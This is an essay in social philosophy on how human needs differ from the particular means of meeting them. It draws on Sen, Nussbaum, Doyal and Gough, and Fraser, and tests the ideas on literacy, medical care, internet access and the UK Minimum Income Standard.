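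A linen shirt is a means of avoiding shame rather than a kind of shame avoidance, so whether it works is a question of fact. Adam Smith thought it worked because people took the lack of one as a sign of a poverty so disgraceful that only very bad conduct could explain it. But a labourer could own the right shirt and people could still despise him. Someone who wants to protect him could also try to change the custom, just as a school could stop setting work that requires a television.

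Researchers can also look for the harm without mentioning shirts, as Tay and Diener did when they studied respect. Townsend's survey of Britain recorded whether people had guests for a meal, took holidays and joined in other common activities. He found that participation fell much faster below a certain income. The economist David Piachaud objected that some of the items were matters of taste and that Townsend hadn't tested the turning point statistically. Still, participation is the sort of observable behaviour Townsend wanted, and its decline is evidence that poverty keeps people out of social life.

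"Avoiding shame" is too abstract in another way. A man who has cheated his neighbour ought to feel ashamed, and nobody thinks he needs help to avoid it. Someone else may feel no shame because she has learned to expect contempt. If the capability were only the absence of a feeling, Sen would be measuring mental states again, which he rejected in the bicycle example.

Shame also depends on whom a person compares herself with. In an early article, Townsend suggested that a few drinks in the pub might be as necessary for belonging to the poorest stratum as a Savile Row suit was for belonging to a wealthier one. A banker who is ashamed of his cheap suit would then lack the same capability that Smith's labourer lacks. Mark Peacock argues that Sen's approach allows for the "affluent poor".

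One way to avoid this result is to keep the word "poverty" for a lack of resources, as Wolff, Lamb and Zur-Szpiro (2015) recommend in *A Philosophical Review of Poverty*. They accept much of Sen's case for capabilities, but argue that his redefinition of poverty would make it very hard to measure and disconnect it from over a century of research. Using the word their way determines whether we call the banker poor, but not whether he lacks something everyone should have.

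A narrower description of the capability than "avoiding shame" works better. Smith counted only what even the poorest respectable people would be ashamed to lack, which excludes Savile Row suits. Following him, we could say that everyone needs to be able to appear in public without other people treating her as inferior because of what she can't afford. This leaves out the cheat and the banker and includes the woman who expects contempt. It is also still plausibly true in every society, which it wouldn't be if it mentioned linen. So the capability has to be fairly abstract to be universal, but Sen's phrase is more abstract than it needs to be.

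### Nussbaum's list

Sen gave examples of capabilities but never a definitive list. Meghnad Desai proposed five that could make Sen's concept measurable. Martha Nussbaum's list, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), has ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She says practical reason and affiliation have a special role because they organise all the others. Each capability matters separately, so a government can't make up for a shortage of one by providing more of another.

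Nussbaum keeps the headings general on purpose. In a passage Gough quotes, she says the items can be "more concretely specified in accordance with local beliefs and circumstances", which she calls multiple realizability. She treats literacy as one such specification, for the modern world. Her best-known example is free speech. German law bans some antisemitic propaganda that American law protects, and she thinks each country's rule may be reasonable given its history.

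Nussbaum's account allows more variation than Sen's thesis does. Smith's labourer and an ancient Roman need different goods for the same capability, whereas Germans and Americans have somewhat different freedoms of speech. Nussbaum also leaves each nation largely free to set the threshold, meaning how much of a capability is enough. But she insists that every citizen reach some basic level of each capability, and calls it unjust and tragic when people systematically fall short.

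Suppose one government decides that six years of schooling is adequate and another decides on twelve. Sen's reasoning would justify the difference if people in the second country needed more schooling to do the same things, such as understand a contract or find work. But if people leaving school in the first country can't understand their contracts, they have less of the capability. Either way, both governments could say they were following Nussbaum's list.

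### Gough's objections

Gough thinks Nussbaum promises to deal with thresholds but "delivers little". He also doubts how she arrived at her list. She began with Aristotle's account of the spheres of life in which everyone has to make choices. She later derived the list from an intuitive idea of human dignity and revised it after discussions in India and elsewhere. She hoped for what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with very different views of the good life could all accept the list. Gough asks what would happen if the people she consulted rejected an item that her philosophical argument supported, and what would stop the list from growing if she consulted people in some two hundred other countries.

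Gough also objects to particular items on Nussbaum's list. He finds it incredible that relations with other species, which Nussbaum admits people haven't agreed about, should rank equally with bodily integrity. He thinks she confuses what individuals need with what societies must provide, since her entry on affiliation also calls for protecting freedom of assembly. She also leaves out health care and a non-hazardous environment, which he considers urgent for poor people.

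Nussbaum can easily defend leaving out health care because it is a means to bodily health, and Doyal and Gough themselves place it below health in their scheme. But she can't defend the whole list this way, because it mentions freedom of assembly, which is partly a means to affiliation. She would be more consistent if she listed only the capabilities and put the institutions that protect them elsewhere.

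The objection about consensus partly succeeds. Nussbaum's argument from dignity could be sound even if nobody had been consulted, and she might be hoping that it will produce agreement. But she also writes that the list "already represents" a type of overlapping consensus. That is a claim about what people think, and discussions in a few countries can't establish it.

Gough concedes that Nussbaum's approach has one clear advantage over his own. She holds that governments should aim to give adults capabilities and leave them free not to use them. A person who is fasting, unlike one who is starving, could eat. Gough says his theory underplays this distinction between having a capability and using it, and that the distinction would help him answer the charge of paternalism. It also lets the universal claim be more specific, because "everyone must be able to eat enough" is true even of the person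 who is fasting, while "everyone must eat enough" is not.

On thresholds, Nussbaum could reply that citizens have a better claim than a philosopher to decide how much of their country's budget should go to schools, and that they know more about what local life demands. Her list still restricts them, because they can't drop education from it or replace it with more health care. Gough is not in a strong position to object, since his constrained optimum set a lower standard for Sri Lanka than for Sweden.

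The reply is weaker where the people below the threshold have little say in setting it. Nussbaum wrote her book largely about women in that position, and some of them may have adapted their hopes to what they could get. She could keep national thresholds but require each government to show that people who reach its threshold can do what the capability describes. A country could then choose six years of schooling, but it would have to raise the figure if its school-leavers couldn't follow the instructions on a medicine bottle.

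## Literacy, medical care and internet access as test cases

According to Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026), a country's literacy rate counts people aged 15 and over who can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. It doesn't show whether they can follow the instructions on a medicine bottle, fill in a job application or understand health advice.

Theorists argue about literacy, medical care and internet access because all three plainly help people, but it is less clear that people need them as such. The same three questions help classify each one. Is it a means to something people need, or a particular form of it? What could replace it, for whom and for how long? What harm do people suffer without it?

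### Reading, schooling and the Vai

Nussbaum, in a passage that Gough quotes, calls literacy "a concrete specification for the modern world" of a more general capability. On this view people have always needed the general capability, and reading is the form it takes now. For most of human history nobody could read, and people passed on laws, family histories and farming knowledge by word of mouth. Indian priests preserved the Vedas by reciting them from memory, repeating the words in several orders to catch mistakes. A farmer in a society without writing lost nothing by being unable to read, but she would have been badly off if nobody had told her what her neighbours knew. The general capability is therefore something like being able to learn and use what others in one's society know.

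But a whole society can go without something it needs, as Alpine villagers went without iodine. If people can't reason well until they learn to read, as many educated people have believed, everyone in an oral society was deprived, whether or not they noticed. In 1965 the head of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, called for faster literacy programmes to overcome deep psychological differences between oral and literate thought. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield found some evidence for such differences when she asked Wolof children in Senegal to sort pictures and objects into groups. Children who went to school changed the basis of their sorting, for example from colour to shape, more often than children who didn't, and found it easier to explain why things belonged together.

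Greenfield's schoolchildren had learned to read, but they had also spent years answering teachers' questions, so her results can't show which experience made the difference. Scribner and Cole's *Literacy without Schooling* (1978) separated literacy from schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia. The Vai had invented a script for their language about 150 years earlier, and they taught it to one another without schools or professional teachers. Between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read and write it.

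Scribner and Cole first gave more than 700 Vai adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those used to support the claims about literate thought. People with more schooling did better, but those who could read the Vai script did no better than those who couldn't read. In later tests, readers of the script did slightly better at a few language tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence.

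Scribner and Cole then changed their approach and watched how the Vai used writing. People who knew the script sent and received between one and forty letters a month, recorded gifts at funerals and kept business accounts. The researchers built new tests around the skills these activities seemed to require. In one, they taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, first in person and then in a dictated letter. Men who could read the script gave much fuller explanations both times. They almost always began with a general description of the game, just as Vai letter-writers begin by telling the reader what the letter is about.

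Another test used an oddity of the script, which has no gaps between words and doesn't mark tone. Readers therefore have to try out strings of syllables aloud until they hear something that makes sense. When Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences broken into syllables, advanced readers understood them better than anyone else, but they had no advantage when the sentences were broken into whole words.

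Reading the script improved the skills people practised when using it but did little for their general reasoning. On every test, some people who couldn't read scored as high as people who could. Spinuzzi (2018), summarising Scribner and Cole's 1981 book, reports that living in a town was the only factor consistently associated with sorting things by category.

Scribner and Cole compared existing groups, so the men who learned the script may already have been better at explaining things. The Vai also used writing for only a few purposes, and Scribner and Cole expected a wider range of uses to produce more general skills. Still, the study is good evidence that people can think without being able to read, and so that lacking literacy is unlike lacking iodine. Scribner and Cole (1978) add in *Unpackaging literacy* that even if people once needed writing to develop a new way of thinking, their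 descendants may be able to learn it from a teacher's conversation or from television.

### What people lose if they can't read

The case for literacy today therefore depends on what people who cannot read miss when everyone around them puts things in writing. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* cites UNESCO figures showing that about 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy skills in 2024, two-thirds of them women. Adult literacy had risen from 86 per cent in 2015 to 88 per cent in 2024, and youth literacy was 93 per cent.

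UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) describes Bora Lwahisa, who ran a small business in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo without always being able to tell her capital from her earnings. After two months of classes in reading, writing and arithmetic, she said she had been operating at a loss and now managed much better. This is one person's account, from the agency that supported the classes, and the arithmetic may have helped her more than the reading. Some traders manage without reading or written arithmetic. In Recife, Brazil, Terezinha Carraher and her colleagues found in 1985 that young street vendors could do sums almost perfectly in their heads while selling, but made many mistakes on similar written sums.

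Nussbaum's word "specification" doesn't quite fit literacy as governments measure it. A specification of something has to be enough to count as that thing, as rice is enough to count as food. But someone can read a simple sentence and still be unable to use a tenancy agreement. Basic literacy is therefore better described as one of the means people need to use their society's knowledge. Nussbaum can reply that she means something more demanding, since her list includes literacy alongside basic mathematics and science as parts of an adequate education.

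"Literacy" also does not specify a language or script. A Vai farmer who writes letters well in the Vai script may be unable to read a summons from a Liberian court, which uses English. UNDP-supported prisons in Benin teach inmates in French, Fon, Yoruba, Fulfulde and Baatonum, so that each can learn in the language that suits their background and plans. A government could guarantee literacy and still help its citizens very little if it did not consider what they have to read.

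People who can't read often ask someone who can. Basu and Foster (1998), in *On Measuring Literacy*, proposed a measure called effective literacy, which gives a population partial credit for this. Let *r* be the share of adults who can read, and *p* the share who can't read but live with someone who can. Effective literacy is then

*r* + *ep*,

where *e* is a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the benefit of reading passes to the rest of the household.

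Suppose that everyone in two villages lives as a couple, the ordinary adult literacy rate in each village is 50 per cent, and *e* is 0.5. In one village every couple includes one reader, so *p* is 0.5 and effective literacy is 75 per cent. In the other, readers have all married readers, so *p* is zero and effective literacy is 50 per cent. *Isolated and Proximate Illiteracy And Why these Concepts Matter in Measuring Literacy* (Basu, Foster and Subramanian, 2000) presents data from Bangladesh which suggest that illiterate people are worse off if nobody in their household can read.

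A relative who reads is an imperfect substitute for a woman's own literacy, because he may be away when a letter comes, and she may not want her husband to read her test results or watch her vote. Relying on him might not harm her health, but it leaves her with less control over her life. Whether he can replace her own literacy depends on whether this lack of control counts as serious harm. For Doyal and Gough, who treat autonomy as a basic need, it often will. A phone that reads text aloud would give her privacy if it works in her language and she can afford one.

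The need for literacy also depends on age. A seventy-year-old farmer who can't read may live out her life without harm if a literate daughter lives next door. Her six-year-old granddaughter might also get by if she stays in the village and her relatives stay helpful, but she would run a serious risk for sixty years or more. That risk counts as a harm, as it does with vaccines and seatbelts, so she needs to learn to read. Wiggins's test, taken strictly, would imply that she doesn't, because she might avoid harm without reading. Adults can still learn later, as the inmates in Benin do in 250 to 300 hours of lessons over six months, but most people who miss school never get that chance. Gough allows that children, unlike adults, may require compulsory education.

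### Medical care, from health to a particular tradition

People use "medical care" for things at several levels of abstraction. Health is the purpose of care, and effective treatment is a means to it for someone who is ill. A clinic is one place to get treatment. A medical tradition, such as Ayurveda, Chinese medicine or modern biomedicine, is a body of theory and practice that may include some treatments that work and others that don't.

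For some diseases, medical researchers can say exactly what "effective treatment" is, so the phrase means more than "whatever makes people better". Rabies is one of the clearest examples. People usually catch it from a dog bite, and once they have symptoms almost all of them die. Washing the wound thoroughly and starting a course of vaccine soon after the bite nearly always prevents the disease. After a severe bite, doctors also inject antibodies. The World Health Organization estimates that rabies kills about 59,000 people a year, mostly in Asia and Africa.

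No local remedy can replace the rabies vaccine. In many places, people bitten by dogs go first to a healer, who may use herbs or prayer. Most of them survive, but most would survive anyway, because many dogs that bite don't have rabies and even a rabid dog's bite often fails to transmit it. The healer's remedies can therefore seem to work until a patient dies. A child in Bihar and a child in Bolivia both need the vaccine within days of a bite, whatever their families believe causes the disease.

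Even the need for rabies vaccine could be more specific. Manufacturers grow the virus for the vaccine in several kinds of cell, and a nurse can inject the vaccine into muscle or skin. It has to stay cold, so there must be a refrigerator within reach, but that could be in a pharmacy or a health worker's house instead of a clinic. Over twenty years, a district could also avoid most human vaccination by vaccinating its dogs. If it keeps about 70 per cent of them vaccinated, the virus stops spreading. A bitten child can't wait for that, and her parents can't arrange it themselves, so she needs the vaccine. The district needs either a large supply of vaccine for people or a smaller supply and dogs free of rabies.

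The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights tried to say what is fixed and what may vary in its General Comment 14, which it adopted in 2000 to explain the right to health. The committee denies that this is a right to be healthy, since no government could guarantee that. It describes instead a right to the facilities, goods, services and conditions that people need for the highest attainable standard of health. It sets four requirements for health services:

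- Availability means that a country has enough of them.
- Accessibility means that everyone can reach and afford them, without discrimination.
- Acceptability means that they respect medical ethics and are culturally appropriate.
- Quality means that they are scientifically and medically sound, with trained staff and approved drugs that haven't expired.

The committee lets the precise facilities vary with a country's level of development, but it expects every government to provide essential drugs as the World Health Organization defines them. It therefore specifies some items down to the individual drug and leaves more general ones open, such as how a country organises its clinics.

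Acceptability and quality can support each other. In a district of Ayacucho, in the Peruvian Andes, most women used to give birth at home. Health workers and local people redesigned the service so that women could give birth upright, holding a rope, with relatives present and staff who spoke Quechua. Sabine Gabrysch and her colleagues reported in 2009 that the share of births in the health centre rose from 6 per cent in 1999 to 83 per cent in 2007. Other things may have changed in those years, but the size of the increase suggests that many women had stayed away because of the centre's customs rather than its medical care. They needed skilled help in case something went wrong, which staff could provide without making them lie on a bed.

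The two requirements can also conflict, as when a family thinks that only the healer should treat a child's dog bite. The committee calls both requirements essential and doesn't rank them in general. In a passage from *A Theory of Human Need* that Gough quotes, Doyal and Gough want experts and the people concerned to settle disputes together and to compromise, but not on the general character of basic needs. By that rule, the healer could wash the wound, say the prayers and take the child to be vaccinated, but his treatment couldn't replace the vaccine.

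Counting medical care as a universal need doesn't favour one medical tradition over the rest, because patients need effective drugs whichever tradition they come from. A fourth-century Chinese handbook recommends treating fevers with sweet wormwood soaked in water and wrung out. In the early 1970s Tu Youyou and her colleagues followed up that recipe and extracted artemisinin, which is now the basis of the standard treatment for the deadliest form of malaria.

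Many conditions are less clear-cut than rabies. Someone with ordinary back pain may improve with exercise, massage, painkillers or simply time, and her preferences are a good reason to choose one over another. So it makes little sense to ask whether "medical care" as a whole is a need or a satisfier, because the most specific level at which the need is universal depends on the condition.

### Cerf and Reglitz on the internet

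Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet's basic protocols, argued in *Internet Access Is Not a Human Right* (2012) that technology is "an enabler of rights, not a right itself". He wrote that human rights should cover only what people need for healthy, meaningful lives, such as freedom from torture and freedom of conscience, and that if we add a particular technology, we will eventually "end up valuing the wrong things". A critical reply in Communications of the ACM recounts his example that people once needed a horse to make a living, but the important right was to make a living, and a right to horses would look foolish today. CircleID's *Vint Cerf* quotes him as saying that we should instead identify "the outcomes that we are trying to ensure".

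Cerf makes two arguments, one about means and one about time. The argument about means is weak. The Universal Declaration already lists medical care, which is a means to health, and Cerf's own criterion of what people need "in order to" live well admits any necessary means. The reply in Communications of the ACM makes the related objection that a human right includes more than an abstract principle. The American constitution, for example, names a machine when it protects freedom "of the press".

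Cerf's horse example is a better argument, because it concerns how long a list of rights has to last. A right that mentions a technology will need rewriting when people stop using that technology. Amnesty International USA's *Is internet access a human right* replies to Cerf with Article 19 of the Universal Declaration, which protects the right to share information "through any media". That abstract wording, written in 1948, covers the internet without amendment. This helps Amnesty's case against governments that shut the internet down, but it also supports Cerf's advice to keep technologies off the list.

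Article 19 mainly protects people from interference. Saying that someone must provide them with a connection goes further. Newspapers have sometimes missed the difference, and Tomalty, in *Is There A Human Right To Internet Access?*, calls it misleading to say that the UN had made access a human right when it had only passed a resolution. That resolution, adopted by the Human Rights Council in 2016, condemned governments for deliberately disrupting access but did not require them to pay for anybody's broadband.

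The philosopher Merten Reglitz argues in *The human right to free internet access* (2020) that internet access is a human right in itself because people need it to lead minimally decent lives. He wants governments to provide it free to those who can't afford it, without monitoring or censorship. A free connection that the police can monitor would be little use to someone who wants to criticise them.

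Reglitz has since based more of his case on everyday tasks. In *Internet access must become human right or we risk ever-widening inequality*, a University of Birmingham report on his 2023 article, he says people use the internet to apply for jobs, send medical information to doctors, claim social security and submit coursework. He calls access a practical necessity for the rights these tasks involve and asks governments to teach basic digital skills too. In *Free Internet Access as a Human Right* (2025), he writes that we have come to rely on the internet to exercise many of our human rights, including free expression and association.

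Internet use is not yet universal. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion don't. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people use it, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. Use is also higher in towns and cities (82 per cent) than in rural areas (63 per cent).

Most people who are offline live within reach of a mobile signal. ITU estimates that 97 per cent of the world's population is covered by at least a 3G network, while 24 per cent don't use the internet. Even if everyone without coverage is offline, about seven in eight offline people live where there is coverage. They may lack money, a phone, skills or a reason to go online. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1 per cent of average income, about three times the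 2 per cent that the industry treats as affordable. A policy that guaranteed only coverage would already have nearly met its goal, with most of these people still offline.

Whether people need the internet depends on what they can do without it. Where few people are online, banks, schools and government offices still have to deal with customers in person, and a farmer who never goes online may miss useful information without suffering serious harm. In Britain, people normally have to go online to claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those on low incomes. In a 2018 government survey, only just over half of claimants managed to register online without help. Britain has also replaced migrants' residence permits with online records, so a migrant who wants to rent a flat usually has to log in to prove that she is allowed to live there. For these claimants and migrants, internet access,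 or a helper who has it, is as necessary as the benefit or the flat.

Cerf could accept all this. He conceded that the case for internet access as a civil right, which a country's law confers, is stronger than the case for it as a human right. Reglitz could likewise accept that nobody needed the internet in 1950. Much of their dispute is therefore about how long, and in how many places, something must be necessary before it counts as a human right. They still disagree about the present, because Reglitz thinks that people everywhere now need access for a minimally decent life, and the farmer seems to be a counterexample. Reglitz's best reply is probably that she lacks a say in decisions that other people now discuss online. Researchers could test this claim about political exclusion by comparing similar villages with and without access.

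### How a convenience becomes a necessity

Sen's pupil who needs a television because her classmates have one is an early example of a satisfier becoming necessary as it spreads. *Understanding (and tackling) need satisfier escalation* (Brand-Correa, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) uses the private car to explain how this happens. "Escalation" here means that people come to require more and more energy and materials to meet the same need. In the car example, that need is economic security, which for most people in rich countries means having a job and being able to get to it.

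In the first half of the twentieth century, many British workers travelled by electric tram. As more people bought cars, governments built roads and gave city streets over to traffic, and employers and housebuilders moved to the edges of towns. Buses and trams lost passengers and fares, so their operators cut services, which pushed more people into cars. Brand-Correa and colleagues call this a "death spiral". People who drove everywhere also forgot how to use the bus network, and jobs with irregular hours became easier to fill with people who drove. The share of people in Britain who considered a car a necessity rose from 22 per cent in 1983 to 44 per cent in 2012.

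The sequence can leave behind the people who changed their habits least. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank branch costs 100,000 a year to run and earns 50 a year from each customer who uses it, so it needs 2,000 customers to break even. In a town with 5,000 customers, the branch survives until more than 3,000 of them have switched to banking online. When it closes, nearly 2,000 people who never chose to bank online need the internet to do their banking, although neither their finances nor their abilities have changed. The consumer group Which? has counted more than 6,000 branch closures by British banks and building societies since 2015.

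Brand-Correa and colleagues sort satisfiers into four "orders", from general to specific: systems of provision, such as road networks and town planning; activities, such as commuting; services, such as mobility; and products, such as the car. They argue that governments achieve most by changing the systems of provision, though this is also the hardest place to start. Penalising people for using a product can be unfair once they depend on it. Their example is the French *gilets jaunes*, who protested when fuel became more expensive.

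For the internet, this would mean that requiring benefit offices and banks to keep a counter or a telephone line does more than handing out tablets. The comparison with cars is imperfect, because a car is expensive and pollutes the air, and Brand-Correa and colleagues want people to use it less, whereas a data plan costs little in most countries. The online service also suits some people better than the older channels did, such as a deaf man who struggled on the telephone or a woman who lives two hours from the nearest office. Keeping both the online service and the counter would suit more people than going back to the counter alone, though the counter costs money to run.

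Some people now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence. When ITU released its 2026 figures, its Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, said that, as AI spreads, people without a connection are "shut out of countless opportunities" to study and find work. ITU adds that connectivity and digital skills will determine who benefits from AI. So far this is mainly another reason to provide internet access. AI would become a need in its own right if the alternatives disappeared, as many bank branches have. This could happen if a health service replaced its nurses' advice line with a chatbot, or if schools set work that pupils couldn't finish in time without AI. Most people can still get comparable help from another person, though someone who lives far from any doctor or lawyer may already have no other source of advice. Even that person would need some system that gives reliable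 answers in a language they understand, and probably not a particular company's product.

### Verdicts by level, population and time-span

The table compares Wiggins's necessity test with Doyal and Gough's every-culture test. In the first, serious risks count as harms. Something passes the second if it promotes health or autonomy in all the cultures of its time.

| Item | For whom | Over what period | Necessity test | Every-culture test | Do they agree? |
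|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being able to learn and use what one's society knows | Everyone | Always | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Basic literacy | A member of a society without writing | Her lifetime | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| Basic literacy | An older adult with a trusted reader close by | The rest of her life | Often fails | Passes today | **No** |
| Basic literacy | A child today | Her lifetime | Passes | Passes | Yes |
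| Rabies vaccine | Someone with a bite from a possibly rabid animal | The next few days | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Routine supply of rabies vaccine for people | A district that could vaccinate its dogs | Twenty years | Mostly fails | Passes | **No** |
| A clinic in the village | Villagers whom a visiting nurse could treat | Five years | Fails | Passes if its treatments work | **No** |
| A particular medical tradition | Anyone | Any | Fails | Fails | Yes |
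| Internet access | Someone whose bank and benefit office still have counters | This year | Usually fails | Probably passes | **No** |
| Internet access | Someone who can claim benefits only online and has no helper | Until another channel opens | Passes | Probably passes | Yes |
| Access to AI | Most people | Now | Fails | Too early to tell | Unclear |

The tests disagree in the same direction each time because something can help people everywhere and still have a substitute. Under the every-culture test, a council would owe the seventy-year-old farmer reading lessons if she wanted them. Under the necessity test, it could leave her to rely on her daughter, but would have to reconsider if the daughter moved away.

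## Who sets the level, and what the choice does to measured deprivation

Whether the council offers the seventy-year-old farmer reading lessons may depend on whom it asks. She may say that she has managed without reading all her life. A literacy specialist may say that everyone needs to read, and the voters may want the money spent on a road. Evidence about literacy can be used to correct any of their factual mistakes, but the council still has to choose whose description of the need to adopt.

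### Fraser on what homeless people need

In a 1989 essay reprinted in *Fortunes of Feminism* (2013), the American philosopher Nancy Fraser argues that theorists have paid too little attention to who interprets people's needs. Like Gasper, she starts from the formula "A needs x in order to y". She thinks general claims of this kind cause little trouble. For example, hardly anyone denies that homeless people in a cold country need shelter in order to live.

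Fraser observes that people usually disagree more as they specify what homeless people need in order to be sheltered. The answer could be permission to sleep beside a hot-air vent, a bed in a hostel or a permanent home. A permanent home could be a high-rise flat far from any jobs or a house designed for two parents and one wage. To keep the home, people may need a rent subsidy, training or day care. To make sure there are enough homes, a government may need to offer builders tax incentives, control rents or take some housing off the market.

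Her questions combine two relations, that of a specific kind to a general category and that of a means to an end. A hostel bed is a kind of shelter, while day care is a means of keeping the job that pays the rent.

Braybrooke hoped that a general concept of need would help people settle policies without having to "descend into the melee". Fraser thinks this leaves out most of the politics. In her example of day care in the United States, one group wanted it to enrich poor children's lives and another wanted it to get mothers off welfare. Employers wanted a more productive workforce, and feminists wanted to shift income and resources to women. All of them could have agreed that families need day care, but they would have designed different programmes and admitted different families.

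At the end of her essay *The Struggle over Needs* (1989), Fraser proposes two tests for telling better interpretations of needs from worse ones. The procedural test is how many of the people affected took part and how equal they were. The test of consequences is whether some groups would end up worse off than others if everyone accepted the interpretation. She says we have to balance the two but doesn't say how.

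Fraser denies that this is relativism, since she holds that some interpretations of needs are better than others even though culture shapes needs. But she denies that an interpretation is better because it matches a need that exists apart from any interpretation. That denial seems wrong for scurvy. A fair and equal meeting of Lind's sailors might have chosen vinegar, one of the treatments he tested, and they would still have needed vitamin C. It is more plausible for homelessness, where the facts leave more room for interpretation.

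Fraser's second test also presupposes some needs. We can't say whether a policy leaves women worse off than men without some idea of what both require. Fraser could accept this, because she doesn't dispute the most general needs. Her theory is then mainly about how to choose among more specific descriptions.

### Combining expert and experiential knowledge

Doyal and Gough start with what experts know, which they call codified knowledge. They take their list of intermediate needs from scientific research on what causes health and autonomy, and from anthropologists' comparisons of cultures. Gough adds that codified knowledge needs to be complemented by experiential knowledge, meaning what people know from living with a need. For example, a hydrologist can tell whether a well is safe to drink from but may not know that the women who use it are afraid to walk there after dark.

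To combine the two, Doyal and Gough borrow from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They say that if everyone in a debate follows fair common rules, the most rational solution is the one that wins the widest agreement. They suggest focus groups as a practical method. A village could choose between a well and a pipe this way, but it couldn't decide that girls don't need health, because the basic needs themselves are still not open to compromise, as in the case of the healer and the rabies vaccine.

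The rule against compromise protects "health" and "autonomy", but it is less clear what else it protects. A doctor in Ayacucho could have said that giving birth lying down was a matter of health and so not open to discussion. She would have been wrong, but no one could have told that from the rule. Someone has to decide which requirements follow from the protected need, and if only experts decide, they can put almost anything beyond discussion.

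### Low expectations, experts and majorities

People often adjust what they want to what they can get, and philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Fraser similarly writes that subordinated groups commonly come to accept interpretations of their needs that work against them. Suppose the women of a village have never expected girls to go to school and, after a discussion in which everyone speaks freely, agree that girls don't need to. Their agreement largely passes Fraser's first test. It fails her second test if the boys go to school, but passes if nobody goes, because then no group is worse off than another.

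Doyal and Gough do better here, because a whole village can fall short of a fixed standard of autonomy. But they still need evidence that these children require schooling, and the villagers may reasonably ask for it.

Nussbaum suggests another kind of evidence. According to Gough, she holds that people judge more reliably when they are informed, respected as equals and free from fear and desperate want, and that people who have learned new capabilities don't want to go back. Women who choose to return to the veil, for instance, rarely insist that all women be forced to wear it. So a ministry could consult people who have lived both with and without schooling. This would help with adaptive preferences, but it wouldn't separate needs from comforts, because few people who have had central heating want to give it up either.

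Experts can also replace one specific need with another while the general need stays the same. Fraser's main example is the American shelters for women whose husbands beat them. Until the 1970s most people treated such violence as a private matter. Feminists set up the first shelters, and many of the counsellors had been beaten themselves. The founders said that to be free of a violent husband, a woman needed a temporary refuge and also a job that could support a family, day care and a permanent home she could afford.

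When local governments began to fund shelters, they also required professional staff. Many were social workers who had learned to see the women's problems in psychiatric terms, and the shelters shifted their focus from jobs and housing to each woman's low self-esteem. Counselling may well have helped some of the women, but it didn't help them pay rent. Fraser's first test identifies what went wrong, which is that the residents had lost their say. Doyal and Gough would also want the residents consulted, though their rule doesn't settle whose view should prevail if residents and staff still disagree.

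Recipients sometimes decide for themselves which of the services offered they need. Fraser describes the sociologist Prudence Rains's study of pregnant black teenagers at an American municipal clinic in the late 1960s. The teenagers accepted the prenatal care and schooling but made fun of the counsellor's questions about their feelings.

Majorities can be unfair too, if they treat their own satisfiers as everybody's needs and other people's as luxuries. Fraser's second test is designed to detect this, whereas Doyal and Gough's rule detects it only when the minority's health or autonomy is at stake.

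### Public groups and a priced list

The Minimum Income Standard is an estimate of what households in the UK need for an acceptable standard of living. Members of the public draw it up, as researchers at Loughborough University explain in the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026). The first groups, in 2008, helped write a general definition of a minimum, which includes food, clothes and shelter, but also what people need "in order to have the opportunities and choices necessary to participate in society".

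Later groups turn this definition into a shopping list. They imagine walking around the home of an invented person whose household is like theirs, and agree on what she needs, how good it should be, where she would buy it and how long it would last. Thinking about someone else may make them less likely to list only what they are used to. A nutritionist turns the meals they suggest into a healthy weekly menu, and other groups check the changes. The researchers then price everything. This is close to the combination of expert and experiential knowledge that Doyal and Gough wanted.

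New groups write the list from scratch every four years and review it in between. The 2026 review involved 13 groups of seven to nine people. An item stays as it is unless a group gives a clear reason to change it and everyone agrees. Groups have considered home internet essential for every type of household since 2014. The 2026 groups added a streaming subscription for working-age adults without children, partly because people talk about the programmes. Going without a streaming subscription doesn't cause serious harm, so the public's minimum is more generous than a list of needs. But the subscription adds only about £1.40 a week, while a single adult's rent is nearly a hundred times as much.

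One discussion in Bristol shows how a majority might go wrong. A man suggested that hair braiding was a luxury. A woman with mixed-heritage children replied that they needed it, and another woman agreed. The groups kept a budget that covers braiding. With only seven to nine people in a room, there might have been nobody to object, although later groups would have had a chance to do so.

The researchers also assume people are in fairly good health and leave out the extra costs of disability or of living somewhere remote. They acknowledge that some people above the minimum will therefore still fall short of an acceptable standard. By Fraser's second test, this is a serious gap if a government uses the figures to set everyone's benefits.

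### From social to private renting

The largest change in 2026 concerned housing. Groups have always wanted a home that is safe, warm, well maintained and big enough. Before 2026, they thought pensioners and families could meet that requirement by renting from a council or housing association. The 2026 groups still considered social housing good enough, but they no longer thought people could get it within a reasonable time, so the researchers now price a private tenancy for everyone. The table shows the gross annual income each household needs in 2026 under each assumption.

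| Household | Social renting | Private renting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pensioner | £15,900 | £21,300 | £5,400 |
| Pensioner couple | £30,600 | £33,400 | £2,800 |
| Lone parent with two children | £59,800 | £67,600 | £7,800 |
| Couple with two children | £73,600 | £77,400 | £3,800 |

The lone parent's rent is only about £2,900 a year higher in the private home, but the income she requires rises by much more, because she pays tax on the extra earnings and her Universal Credit falls as she earns more. If she is out of work, benefits cover 44 per cent of her minimum after housing costs in social housing and 36 per cent in private housing.

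In Wiggins's terms, the groups removed social housing from the set of feasible futures. The general need for a decent home has not changed, but the specific need now costs more to meet, and the housing that meets it is less secure. Several participants worried that a private landlord could sell the property and make them leave, so they had lowered their expectations of housing even as its price rose. This looks like an adaptive preference, except that they knew what they were giving up.

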